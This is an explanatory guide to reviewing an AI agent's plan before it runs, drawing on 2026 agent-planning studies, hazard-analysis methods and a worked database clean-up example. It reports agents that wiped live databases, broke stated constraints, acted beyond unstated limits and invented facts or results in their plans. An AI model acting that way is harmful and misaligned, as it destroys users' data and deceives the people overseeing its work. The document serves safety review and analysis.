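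Other results go against the pattern. In November, *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design three-dimensional parts with computer-aided design software. Of 151 failed attempts, 95 never produced a valid solid and 56 produced one with the wrong features or dimensions. Visible failures can still be the majority of failures in a technical task late in 2026. But a reviewer has more reason to worry about the other 56, about 12 per cent of all 468 attempts, because nothing stops someone from manufacturing those parts.

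The likelier source of harm also depends on the model family. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) compared open models on IT operations tasks. In 89 to 91 per cent of the Qwen models' failures, the model completed the run but gave a wrong answer. For Phi models working on system reliability, 64.9 per cent of failures were runs that hit a tool error or ran out of steps.

Running the agent again is a poor test for silent flaws. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had coding agents attempt the same software repairs several times. When an agent misread a problem, it tended to write nearly the same wrong repair on every run. Producing the example plan three times in a row would show that the agent is consistent, but not that it understood the request.

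### Errors in the plans themselves

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) grades plans directly. It tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 fields. Some cases asked for a complete plan and others for only the next few actions. A language model graded the answers and marked six kinds of error, and a plan could contain more than one kind. The table shows how often each error appeared in complete plans by a strong model and by an older one, and which kind of plan flaw each error most resembles.

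| Error | Closest kind of plan flaw | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | Aimed at another goal | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Leaving part of the task undone | Incomplete | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Violating a constraint or instruction | Wrong | 16.4% | 43.7% |
| Faulty logic, such as bad order or missing prerequisites | Wrong or incomplete | 6.3% | 36.4% |
| Misusing a tool | Wrong | 2.3% | 15.2% |
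| Inventing facts or results | Wrong | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| *Plans judged correct* | | *74.5%* | *19.5%* |

The stronger model made fewer errors of every kind, but some kinds declined more than others. GPT-5 almost never left out part of the task, but about one in six of its plans broke a constraint. Step 6 of the example plan also breaks a constraint, the ban on downtime.

The tiny rate of misunderstood goals is less reassuring than it looks, since people often express requests badly or leave things out. Another June benchmark, *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), rewrote clear requests to omit essential details, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0 to 24.8 per cent. Among the models whose failures it analysed, the most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order, particularly changing data before looking up the necessary information. A plan that deletes records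 before anyone has tested the archive has a similar fault.

Planners also tend to produce a plan when they should refuse. When Sun and colleagues included some impossible tasks, GPT-5 declined only 40 per cent of those with missing information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16 per cent of those that needed an unavailable tool. Adding irrelevant tools to the list reduced the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct by 22 percentage points. An agent with access to many systems therefore needs closer plan review than one with a few tools chosen for the job.

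In a study by Sun and colleagues, reviewing plans improved their execution but left many failures in place. A second model criticised each draft plan, the original model revised it once, and the same executor ran both versions. In one simulated environment, the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct rose from 35.0 to 65.5 per cent, but the average reward for the completed tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Execution also improved much less than the plans did for the other models and in the other environment. The executor may already have been working around some of the flaws in the original plans, or it may have failed at some of the corrected ones.

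Automatic checks catch the crudest flaws in a plan, which better models also produce less often. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), plans failed validation after one attempt at repair in 23 per cent of turns with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but in only 4 per cent with GPT-5 mini. Plans that passed could still contain extra or misordered steps that changed the state of the system. A reviewer should not spend much time on faults that a validator would reject.

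### Failures that are hard to classify

Sometimes the plan is reasonable and the executor follows it, but planning and execution rest on different beliefs about the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined agents that used separate models for planning and acting in two grid-based puzzle games. In 85.0 per cent of failures, the planner and executor had incompatible views of the game state. In 31.1 per cent, the executor's actions did not pursue the goal it had received. Some failures fell into both categories. Simple lack of ability accounted for 8.4 per cent.

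A language model did that sorting, and models are not yet good at it. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked several models to identify the causes of agents' failures. The best, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15 per cent of the time. The task is hard partly because the first mistake in a log may not be the one that mattered, since the agent may have corrected it later. Bi and colleagues therefore look for the mistake whose later effects best explain the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) adds the handoff from planner to executor as a separate place where a failure can start.

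Real incidents are harder still to judge, because the people who describe them may have reasons to prefer one explanation. An outage in December 2025 centred on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Unnamed employees said that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", while Amazon blamed misconfigured access. The employees' account suggests that the plan was flawed, and Amazon's explains why the agent was able to carry it out. They can both be true, because tighter permissions might have blocked the deletion without making the plan any better.

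According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

Whether the plan was flawed depends on what the agent had written down. If it planned to reset the test database but connected to the live one, it made an execution error, which the guide word "other than" would cover. If the plan already contained the live database's address, the plan was wrong, as at Atlassian. In either case, the plan could have included a step to confirm which database the agent had reached, and a reviewer can ask for that step without deciding whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

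Incident counts do not settle the question either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, and its list cannot show how often agents do harm without a count of the runs that went well.

### Dividing the effort

The plan is more likely to be the main source of harm when a computer will run exact commands than when an agent has to find its way through unfamiliar websites. In both cases, the reviewer should start with the plan, because changing it can make an earlier review of its execution useless.

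How a reviewer first divides time between the plan and its execution depends on the task. If the plan gives exact commands and inputs, about three quarters of the time should go to the plan. If it states only goals and leaves the agent to work out the actions, the reviewer should ask for more detail or divide the time equally. A long run is a reason to give execution more time, since errors have more chances to build up. These proportions are judgements, and none of the studies measured them.

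The reviewer can then adjust the starting point using the same model's record on similar work, if one exists. The record is most useful when it separates runs that finished with a wrong result, runs that stopped with an error, and runs in which the agent departed from a sound plan. If many runs followed the plan and still produced wrong results, that is a reason to spend more time reviewing the plan. Many departures from sound plans are a reason to spend more time on execution. Runs that stopped need a closer look because either the plan or its execution could be the cause. The record will understate silent failures because people can't log failures they don't notice.

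Reversibility overrides both of these considerations, so any step that nobody can undo should get a full check of the plan and its execution, even if the review takes longer than intended. Such steps are common. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans by six models for 100 cooking tasks and found that, depending on the model, 20 to 45 per cent of plans contained at least one irreversible failure, and 29 to 52 per cent contained a failure that raised no error at the time but spoiled the result or made it unsafe. The engineer also can't count on being able to step in once the agent has started. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

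For the example plan, the engineer should first ask the agent for the exact commands behind the eight steps. With those commands, the plan counts as a task that a computer runs as written. Because there is no record for this agent, the engineer should start from the default of spending three quarters of the review time on the plan. In a two-hour review, that leaves 90 minutes for the plan and 30 for its execution. At the pace of the Phillips review, 30 minutes is enough to apply the guide words to three or four steps. The engineer should begin with steps 4 and 5, which permanently delete customer records and backups, and then check step 3, because the export may soon be the only copy left.

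## Writing down what the plan must achieve and must not do

The engineer has 90 minutes for the plan itself but nothing to compare it with, because a HAZOP team would use the plan as its standard, and here the plan may be wrong. Even a strong HAZOP team can miss a need that the design leaves out. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a fertiliser plant where an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions before start-up but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply when one of the reactors tripped. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

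The engineer needs an *intent statement*: a record, made without using the plan, of what the job must achieve and what must not happen.

### Why the statement comes first, and from someone else

Suppose the engineer reads the example plan before writing down what a good plan would do. Step 2 selects customers with no login for 24 months, so one criterion will probably be that the agent deletes only those customers. The plan will meet this criterion because the criterion came from the plan. Nobody will have asked whether logins are a good way to tell which records the company can spare. This circular review can show that the steps are consistent with each other, but not that they do what the requester wanted.

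The planner should not write the criteria either. Agents tend to repeat their misreadings, as the agents in *Confident and Wrong* did, so a misreading in the plan would probably appear in the planner's criteria too.

Leveson argues that most software-related losses now come from errors in the requirements, and that the software does exactly what its developers intended. She finds a similar problem in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. During a restart, operators warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst until the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief valves worked as designed. Operators without the necessary experience had written the work instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them.

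A separate author might not have helped at Moerdijk, because that person could have shared the designers' and operators' belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. An intent statement therefore has to include its author's assumptions, so that someone can check them.

### The five parts

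The statement begins with the desired result and how people will recognise it. "Free some space" is too loose, because an agent could free one gigabyte and report success. The author should state how much space to free and how to confirm it without relying on the agent's own report.

The next items to write down are the unacceptable losses, which are harms the requester would not accept even if the job succeeded. The limits follow. They must hold at every moment, not only at the end, because a final check could miss an hour-long outage at noon if the service has since recovered.

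The permissions describe what the executor may do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an American access-control standard to identify what a safe instruction must specify: the action, the object and the environment. They note that the Cursor agent that wiped a company's database was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, but that nothing in the instruction confined it there.

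The last things to write down are the assumptions about the starting state. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants prerequisites at the start of a procedure, so that the operator can check that it is safe to proceed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises nuclear plants to identify the assumptions behind each procedure and to review the procedure when one of them changes. It suggests keeping the assumptions in a supporting document, because including them makes the procedure harder to use. An intent statement can serve as that document.

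### Deriving limits from losses

Most people can name a loss they fear more easily than a limit that would prevent it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson helped to develop, offers a way to derive limits from losses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the whole method, but a reviewer who wants limits needs only its first stage, which moves from losses to hazards to constraints.

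A loss involves something of value to a stakeholder, such as a life, a piece of equipment, confidential information or the mission. The stakeholders must choose the losses before any analysis begins. One approach is to list the stakeholders, ask what each values, and turn each answer into a loss.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. The people running the system must be able to control it and must never want it. For a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Wind direction also affects how many people die, but it is not a hazard because the operators can't control it. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because aircraft have to fly to be useful.

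A constraint usually requires the opposite of a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must stay at least that far apart. A constraint can also specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. The constraint should not prescribe a solution, since that might rule out a better one.

For the database, one loss to prevent is the destruction of a paying customer's data. A matching hazard is having only one usable copy of that data. No data is missing yet, but a single disk fault would destroy that copy. The plan must therefore keep at least two usable copies at all times. A reviewer can check this limit whatever method the plan uses.

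The *STPA Handbook* advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. It also warns readers accustomed to other methods not to write hazards as deviations from a specified function, since the specification may be wrong.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to AI agents. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, but its email to colleagues reveals the reason. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information, and one requirement is that emails contain only essential details of the event. The other people at the meeting are also stakeholders, and they value prompt notice, which leads to a second requirement.

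Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into formal rules that separate software enforces, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. This is worth doing for a system in regular use, but the translation can go wrong. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. A person should compare any formal version with the plain-language statement, which should take precedence if the two differ.

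### Emergency procedures after Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants already write some procedures against a separate standard. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission then reformed how plants wrote emergency procedures and published its guidance, NUREG-0899, in 1982.

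Under this system, the technical content of a procedure comes from separate guidelines. Groups of plant owners worked with the reactor vendors and the NRC to write generic guidelines, which set out a strategy for controlling accidents. Each plant then produced its own version and had to justify any differences from the generic one. It also submitted a style guide for its procedure writers, and its programmes for checking the procedures and training people to use them. A quarter of a century after NUREG-0899, the NRC (2007) was still asking applicants for guidelines based on accident analysis.

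A finished procedure then goes through two checks. One is verification, in which staff compare the procedure with the technical guidelines. A match shows that nothing important was lost or changed between the two documents, but the guidelines themselves may still be wrong. If they omit a danger, a verified procedure will omit it too.

In validation, people try the procedure out, for example in a simulator. The HSE recommends a similar check for chemical plants, preferably by walking through the procedure on site before issuing it. Validation establishes that people can follow the steps with the equipment they have. A simulator can also show that the steps work, but only for the accidents tried, and it may be based on the same false belief as the procedure. Moerdijk's designers believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, so a simulator they built would presumably have shown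 no reaction.

Having both checks on paper did not guarantee good procedures. In early 1988, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the agency stopped checking compliance with the procedure-writing programmes and began examining whether the procedures themselves were technically adequate and usable. Its inspections of 28 plants found numerous problems, most of which came from weaknesses in how the plants wrote and checked the procedures and trained people to use them.

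For an AI system's plan, verification means comparing the plan with the intent statement, and validation could mean a trial on a copy of the database. In the precedent, the generic guidelines were outline procedures, so a bad strategy could carry over into the detailed version and still pass verification. An intent statement avoids this problem by leaving out the method, but the comparison is harder because the reviewer has no matching steps to check against and must work out what each step of the plan would do.

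### What agents do when a request is incomplete

Few requests contain all five parts. An agent could ask for the rest, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents do.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 48 tasks that had full instructions, then made the goal, context or limits vague or removed them. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table compares full instructions with those that left something out.

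| Left out of the instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A requester will usually notice a missing goal, because the work remains unfinished. Missing limits are harder to notice, because the work gets done and looks fine. The test that produced the zero was harsh, since the researchers had put forbidden tools within reach and failed any run that broke a rule the agent had never seen. But it shows that nobody should rely on an agent to guess such rules.

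The agents seldom asked about missing limits, so answering their questions would have helped little. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points where the limits were missing. They advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first.

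Ji and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents given 2,208 instructions for software operations, such as deleting old branches of code. When the agents acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and model, or 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique object, 67.9 per cent of the runs with an action were safe and correct, compared with 8.6 per cent when the reference was vaguest.

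Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread through a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 per cent). How often they asked a question varied from 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs. The tests used small or inexpensive models, so the best current ones may do better.

Asking questions can recover much of what a request leaves out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could otherwise complete. With two details missing, the model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 38.7 per cent of tasks. That rose to 80.6 per cent when it could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which agents failed without the missing detail, so missing details would probably do less harm in ordinary requests.

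The hard part of writing down a plan's requirements is knowing what to ask. In November, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator, based on the recorded behaviour of 19 people, knew facts that were missing from the request and the records. The share of first plans that were impossible to carry out was 5 to 28 per cent when the models received every fact at the start, and 58 to 98 per cent when they had to ask the operator for the missing facts.

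Tang and colleagues also calculated how much each fact mattered, using a measure called regret:

*regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)*

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so there is no need to ask about it. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1 changed the best plan, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 did not. Excluding one model that asked almost nothing, the models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of similar facts that did not.

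The people in the study were not much more forthcoming. After seeing a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 per cent of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The rules of the experiment added to the difficulty, because operators could answer only questions about specific objects. In an ordinary conversation, an agent could ask whether there was anything else it should know.

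Telling an agent to ask questions does not reliably make up for an incomplete request. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. An engineer can't assume that a request was complete just because the agent asked no questions.

### Whether people can state their intent in advance

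These results also support the objection that people writing intent statements cannot say in advance everything they want. Pu and colleagues point out that users may not know which details a task needs. The people in Tang and colleagues' study had the relevant facts in front of them and still left some out.

One reply is that a short list of losses is much easier to write than a full description of the goal. The author has to know which losses the company can't accept, but not everything that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* suggests that seven to ten hazards are usually enough, even for an aircraft. Modern emergency procedures at nuclear plants also work from a short list. According to the IAEA, operators used to have to diagnose an event before they could choose the right procedure. Now they can respond first to threats to three barriers: the cladding round the fuel, the boundary of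 the cooling system, and the containment.

The Moerdijk accident also supports this reply. Nobody there would have thought to write that ethylbenzene must not react with the catalyst, but someone could have written that the reactor pressure must never exceed a certain value. That requirement covers the accident, and writing it doesn't require knowing the chemistry.

The reply is convincing for a narrow job such as freeing disk space. It is weaker for an agent with a broad role, since Doshi and colleagues consider precise safety requirements hard to state for general-purpose agents. A list of losses also cannot replace a stated result, because a plan that does nothing may break no limits. The stated result will often be incomplete, and the reviewer should expect to go back to the requester about it.

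The statement can change after the reviewer has read the plan. If a step brings to mind a loss that nobody listed, the reviewer should add it and note when. Only the requester should be able to relax a limit, and never merely because the plan breaks it, since the plan would then be judged by a standard changed to fit it.

### The statement for the example plan

The engineer has already read the agent's plan, so a colleague who has not seen it writes the statement. The colleague is responsible for the customer records and works from the original request, which didn't say how much space to free. The engineer explains that the database grows by 10 GB a month, that the company will move it to a larger disk in six months, and that 20 GB should always remain free, so the job must leave at least 80 GB free.

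To find other missing facts, the colleague checks for the five kinds that Tang and colleagues built into their tasks: unwritten rules, sudden accidents, new information, system changes that nobody has recorded yet, and errors in the records. The colleague learns that nobody runs large jobs on the last night of the month, when the company sends its bills, and that the customer table is sometimes wrong about who is paying.

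| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | At least 80 GB is free on the database's disk. The engineer reads the figure from the operating system when the job ends and again a week later. |
| Unacceptable losses | L1: a paying customer's data. L2: customers' use of the service. L3: the confidentiality of customer data. |
| Limits at every moment | The company has at least two usable copies of every paying customer's records, on separate storage (L1). No downtime: the database answers every customer request within five seconds (L2). At least 20 GB of the disk is free (L2). No person or program gains standing access, meaning access that outlasts the job (L3). If any limit fails, the agent stops and alerts the engineer. |
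| Permissions | On the live customer database, the agent may read data and measure tables. It may copy records to the company's archive. It may delete only those customer records that the colleague has approved from a list. Anything else needs new approval. |
| Assumptions to check first | The disk has 40 GB free. The billing system is right about who is paying. Last night's backup is complete, and someone has restored records from it. The agent's present access expires when the job ends. No billing run is due. |

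"No downtime" needed a numerical limit, because otherwise a planner could argue that a four-minute wait is only a delay. The colleague chose five seconds, and the engineer agreed.

When the colleague checks the assumptions, nobody can remember restoring anything from a recent backup. Until someone restores from one, the company cannot be sure that it has two usable copies, and the first limit may be broken before the agent runs any commands.

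## Checking the plan as if every step went right

In a *perfect-execution check*, the reviewer assumes that the executor carries out every step exactly as written, and traces the effects from the starting state to the end. This assumption rules out execution errors, so if the plan still breaks a limit or misses the required result, either the plan is flawed or the reviewer is mistaken about how the system works.

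### The algorithm

```
state = the facts, measured just before the check
TEST state

for each step in the plan:
    if the intent statement does not permit the step:  record FAIL
    if a precondition of the step is false:            record FAIL
    if nobody knows whether it is true:                record UNKNOWN
    for each moment (while the step runs, after it ends):
        apply the step's effects to state
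        add whatever follows from those effects
        TEST state

compare state with the result in the intent statement

TEST: for each limit in the intent statement,
      record FAIL if state breaks it, UNKNOWN if nobody can tell
```

The reviewer first records the facts that the limits and the result depend on. For the example plan, these are the free space on the disk, the number of usable copies of each paying customer's records, whether customers can use the database, and who has access to it. At each step, the reviewer checks the permissions and preconditions, updates the facts as the step would change them, works out what else follows, and tests every limit. After the last step, the reviewer compares the facts with the result the requester wanted.

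The plan passes only if the record contains no FAIL or UNKNOWN. After a FAIL, the reviewer should carry on as if the step had worked, because later steps may have faults of their own.

The inner loop is there because the limits also apply while a step is running.

### The example plan, step by step

| Step | What the check predicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 GB is free. Nobody has shown that a recent backup works. | UNKNOWN: two usable copies |
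| 1. List tables | Nothing changes. | Pass |
| 2. Select customers | The list covers 60 GB of records, some of which belong to paying customers. | Pass, because selecting changes nothing |
| 3. Export records | The agent writes about 60 GB, but the plan does not say where. | UNKNOWN: free space |
| 4. Delete records | The disk still has 40 GB free. Some paying customers' software stops working. | FAIL: service; no approved list |
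| 5. Delete old backups | The database's disk gains no space. The company has fewer copies. | FAIL: not permitted |
| 6. Run VACUUM FULL | The command needs about 120 GB and locks the table. | FAIL: free space; service |
| 7. Give the agent a role | The agent keeps its access after the job. | FAIL: standing access |
| 8. Report the result | Nothing changes. | Pass |
| End | About 40 GB is free, and the job needed 80 GB. | FAIL: result |

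The space problem begins at step 4. According to PostgreSQL's *VACUUM* manual page, deleted rows stay in the table until a vacuum removes them, so the table still takes up 180 GB after the deletion. VACUUM FULL then writes a new copy of the table and keeps the old one until the new copy is complete. With 60 GB of rows deleted, the new copy needs about 120 GB. Writing it would break the 20 GB limit after 20 GB and fill the disk after 40 GB, with about 80 GB still to write.

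The manual for a newer version is stricter. PostgreSQL's *Introduce the REPACK command* explains that the REPACK command in PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November 2026, absorbs the functions of VACUUM FULL. PostgreSQL's *REPACK* also describes a copy that leaves out deleted rows, but it calls for free space at least equal to the size of the table and its indexes, which here would be 180 GB or more. The disk has only 40 GB free, too little by either figure, so the engineer does not need to decide which figure is better.

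A reviewer who checked the limits only after each step could miss the shortage. According to the plan, by the end of step 6 the lock has been released and the smaller table leaves 100 GB of the current disk free. The step would therefore pass unless someone had listed the space for the new copy as a precondition.

The lock is a separate fault. According to the manual, VACUUM FULL needs an exclusive lock on the table while it works, so customers' requests to that table have to wait. The engineer doesn't know how fast the disk is, but it would have to write 24 GB per second to copy 120 GB within the five-second limit. REPACK has a CONCURRENTLY option that holds this lock only briefly at the end, but the company runs version 18, which doesn't have REPACK, and the option would still need space for the copy.

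The flaw in step 2 is harder to see, because the query does what the plan describes. The company's website records a login when a person signs in. Some customers never sign in, because their own software connects to the service with a key. They may use the service every hour and still have had no login for 24 months. The engineer's colleague compares the agent's selection with the billing system and finds that 15 of the 60 GB belong to paying customers of this kind. After step 4, their software would request records that were no longer there.

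To find this flaw, the reviewer has to ask what happens as a result of a deletion and know a fact that isn't in the plan. A corrected list would cover 45 GB. If the company could return that space to the disk, 85 GB would be free, which is still enough.

### CHECKOP and its pump rules

*Computer-Aided HAZOP of Batch Processes* (Chung and McCoy, 2004) describes CHECKOP, a prototype that simulates written instructions for batch plants, which make a product in separate stages instead of continuously. The user supplies a description of the plant and a list of instructions in a fixed format. A library gives the preconditions and effects of each action, and the program applies the instructions one at a time, updating the state of the plant after each.

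In an early test, CHECKOP followed six instructions for filling a kettle with water from a kitchen tap. The researchers then replaced the kitchen tap with a soft-drink tap in every instruction. The altered procedure was consistent, as Atlassian's script and list were, but CHECKOP warned that the tap did not contain water. It could detect the mismatch because the instruction to fill the kettle also specified water. For the same reason, a plan is easier to check if it states the expected result of each step.

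CHECKOP's developers meant it to test both the instructions as written and deviations from them. *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies* (Palmer and Chung) warns that the procedure supplied "is not necessarily correct" and says that simulation will confirm whether it achieves its results without unexpected effects. *Computer-aided hazard identification of batch operations* (Palmer, 2008) describes the same two uses. Neither paper says the unaltered procedure must be run first, and the worked examples in both cover only altered versions, in which an instruction is missing, early or late. Chung and McCoy also describe the simulator as working through these altered versions. A reviewer should run the plan as written first, since there is little point in studying departures from a plan that fails even when followed correctly.

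The two papers also give different rules for starting a pump. In the 2004 version, the pump must have an open path to the vessel it is filling, so the example procedure opens the valve on the pump's outlet before starting the pump. In the later version, that valve must be closed when the pump starts, and the next instruction must open it. Each version would therefore flag the other's example procedure. Expert engineers had verified the later rules, but a user of the earlier version would have had no warning that its result was wrong.

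CHECKOP could also miss whole classes of harm. The later version had about forty rules and simulated only the movement of gases and liquids. It did not simulate chemical reactions, so it could not have predicted the explosion at Moerdijk.

### A robot's plan and a logical knowledge base

A system for household robots runs nearly the same algorithm without a human reviewer. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan, and a separate program simulates the plan on a copy of its description of the room. For each action, the program checks the preconditions and applies the effects. A logical reasoner then works out what follows, and the program looks for any state that its safety rules define as unsafe.

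One plan heats a pot in a microwave oven in seven steps. The robot finds the oven, picks up the pot, goes back to the oven, opens it, puts the pot in, closes the door and turns the oven on. The first six steps pass. The pot's material is not in the description of the room, but the reasoner has a general rule that all pots are metal. At step 7 it combines this rule with the position of the pot and the state of the oven, and the program rejects the plan.

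If a plan is unsafe, the planner receives an explanation and tries again. If a necessary fact is missing, the system prompts the user for it and restarts the check. A language model drafted 124 safety rules from about 40 safety documents, and three experts accepted 92 of them, some after editing. The researchers wrote another 13 by hand to cover everyday physical common sense.

The table compares versions of the system on a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

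| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals met | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with the safety rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Check that rejects plans without explaining why | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Check using the rules from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| Check using the hand-written rules | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
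| Full system | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Putting the rules in the planner's prompt produced most of the gain in safety, cutting the share of plans with a hazardous action from 11.9 to 0.9 per cent, and the check removed the rest. The check's explanations were also valuable, because a planner given only a rejection abandoned many tasks it could have done safely. An engineer who sends a plan back should likewise say which fact and which limit led to the rejection.

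The rules from documents had almost no effect on their own, probably because the benchmark's hazards are mostly simple physical ones, while many of the rules deal with dangers such as contaminated food and toxic gas. A large rule base can make a reviewer confident even when it doesn't cover the plan's hazards.

The score of zero also depended on accurate descriptions of the scenes, which a person had checked for this test. The researchers' image-based system was 76.3 per cent accurate when it described 30 scenes. Wu and colleagues point out that if it overlooks a bottle of chemicals, the check cannot detect the hazard. When they planted errors in the descriptions, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, the system always stopped to ask a question. But a false statement that contradicts nothing else would give it no reason to ask. Even with accurate descriptions, the full system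 failed to reject 12.1 per cent of the inherently unsafe tasks.

### Four ways to do the check

Safety checks on an agent's plan can happen before, during or after execution. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 dealt with checks before execution, eight with checks during it, six with checks afterwards, and nine with none of these. A check before execution can stop a plan before it does anything irreversible, but requires the whole plan. A check during execution can handle a plan the agent makes up as it goes, but cannot examine actions the agent has not yet chosen. A check afterwards helps with the next plan.

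The perfect-execution check belongs in the first group. The verified systems in the review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. The example plan is well within that range, but a coding agent's run of several hundred actions exceeds it. For a long run, the reviewer can check one stage at a time and approve each stage only after the agent has written it out.

There are four main ways to do the check.

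| Method | What it needs | How it could pass the example plan |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Measurements, manuals and people who know the system | Nobody in the room knows that some customers connect only by software |
| Dry run or simulator | A copy that behaves like the live system | The copy has a bigger disk and no customers |
| Formal plan validator | A formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal | The description leaves out the space that VACUUM FULL needs |
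| Language model predicting effects | The exact commands and the relevant facts | The model overlooks an effect, or the prompt omits a fact |

Checking **on paper** takes the least effort, and it was enough to find both faults in step 6. The arithmetic took one line. The method works best when the reviewer reads the manual page for each command that changes something, because a reviewer working from memory may forget the temporary copy or the lock.

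**A dry run** is most useful for step 2. The agent can run the selection on the live database without changing anything and give the colleague the resulting list. Step 4 is riskier, but the engineer can try it on a copy of the database inside a transaction, a group of commands that the database can undo together. PostgreSQL does not allow VACUUM inside a transaction, so the engineer would have to let step 6 run to the end on the copy.

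The copy also has to match the live system in everything that affects the limits. If it sits on a 2 TB disk, VACUUM FULL will finish and the plan will appear to work. If nobody is using the copy, the test won't show whether the lock delays users. Atlassian's staging environment had the same weakness because it did not contain the identifiers that caused the damage.

A formal plan validator such as VAL can check the plan automatically. VAL reads a PDDL description of the possible actions, together with a starting state, a goal and a plan. It applies the actions in order and reports whether each precondition holds and whether the plan reaches the goal. For a task that an agent performs every week, this is more reliable than a spreadsheet check by a reviewer who may be tired.

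The description is the weak point because language models often get the meaning wrong when they translate into PDDL. The syntax gives little sign of these errors. On the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, so a validator would accept them and might then approve a bad plan. One precaution is to test the validator with a plan that should fail, such as the example plan with its original step 6. If that plan passes, the description is missing something.

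PDDL also makes the closed-world assumption that any fact not stated in the description is false. Step 2 of the example plan similarly takes the absence of a login as proof that nobody uses the account. Wu and colleagues chose a logic with the open-world assumption, under which an unstated fact is unknown. This is a safer way to handle unstated facts, but it does not help with missing rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, without a rule about living things in microwave ovens, their system could not infer that putting a cat in one is unsafe.

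### How well language models predict effects

A language model can replace a simulator. The reviewer describes the current state and the next command, and the model predicts the result. This is quick and needs no formal description, but several weaknesses limit how far a reviewer can rely on the prediction.

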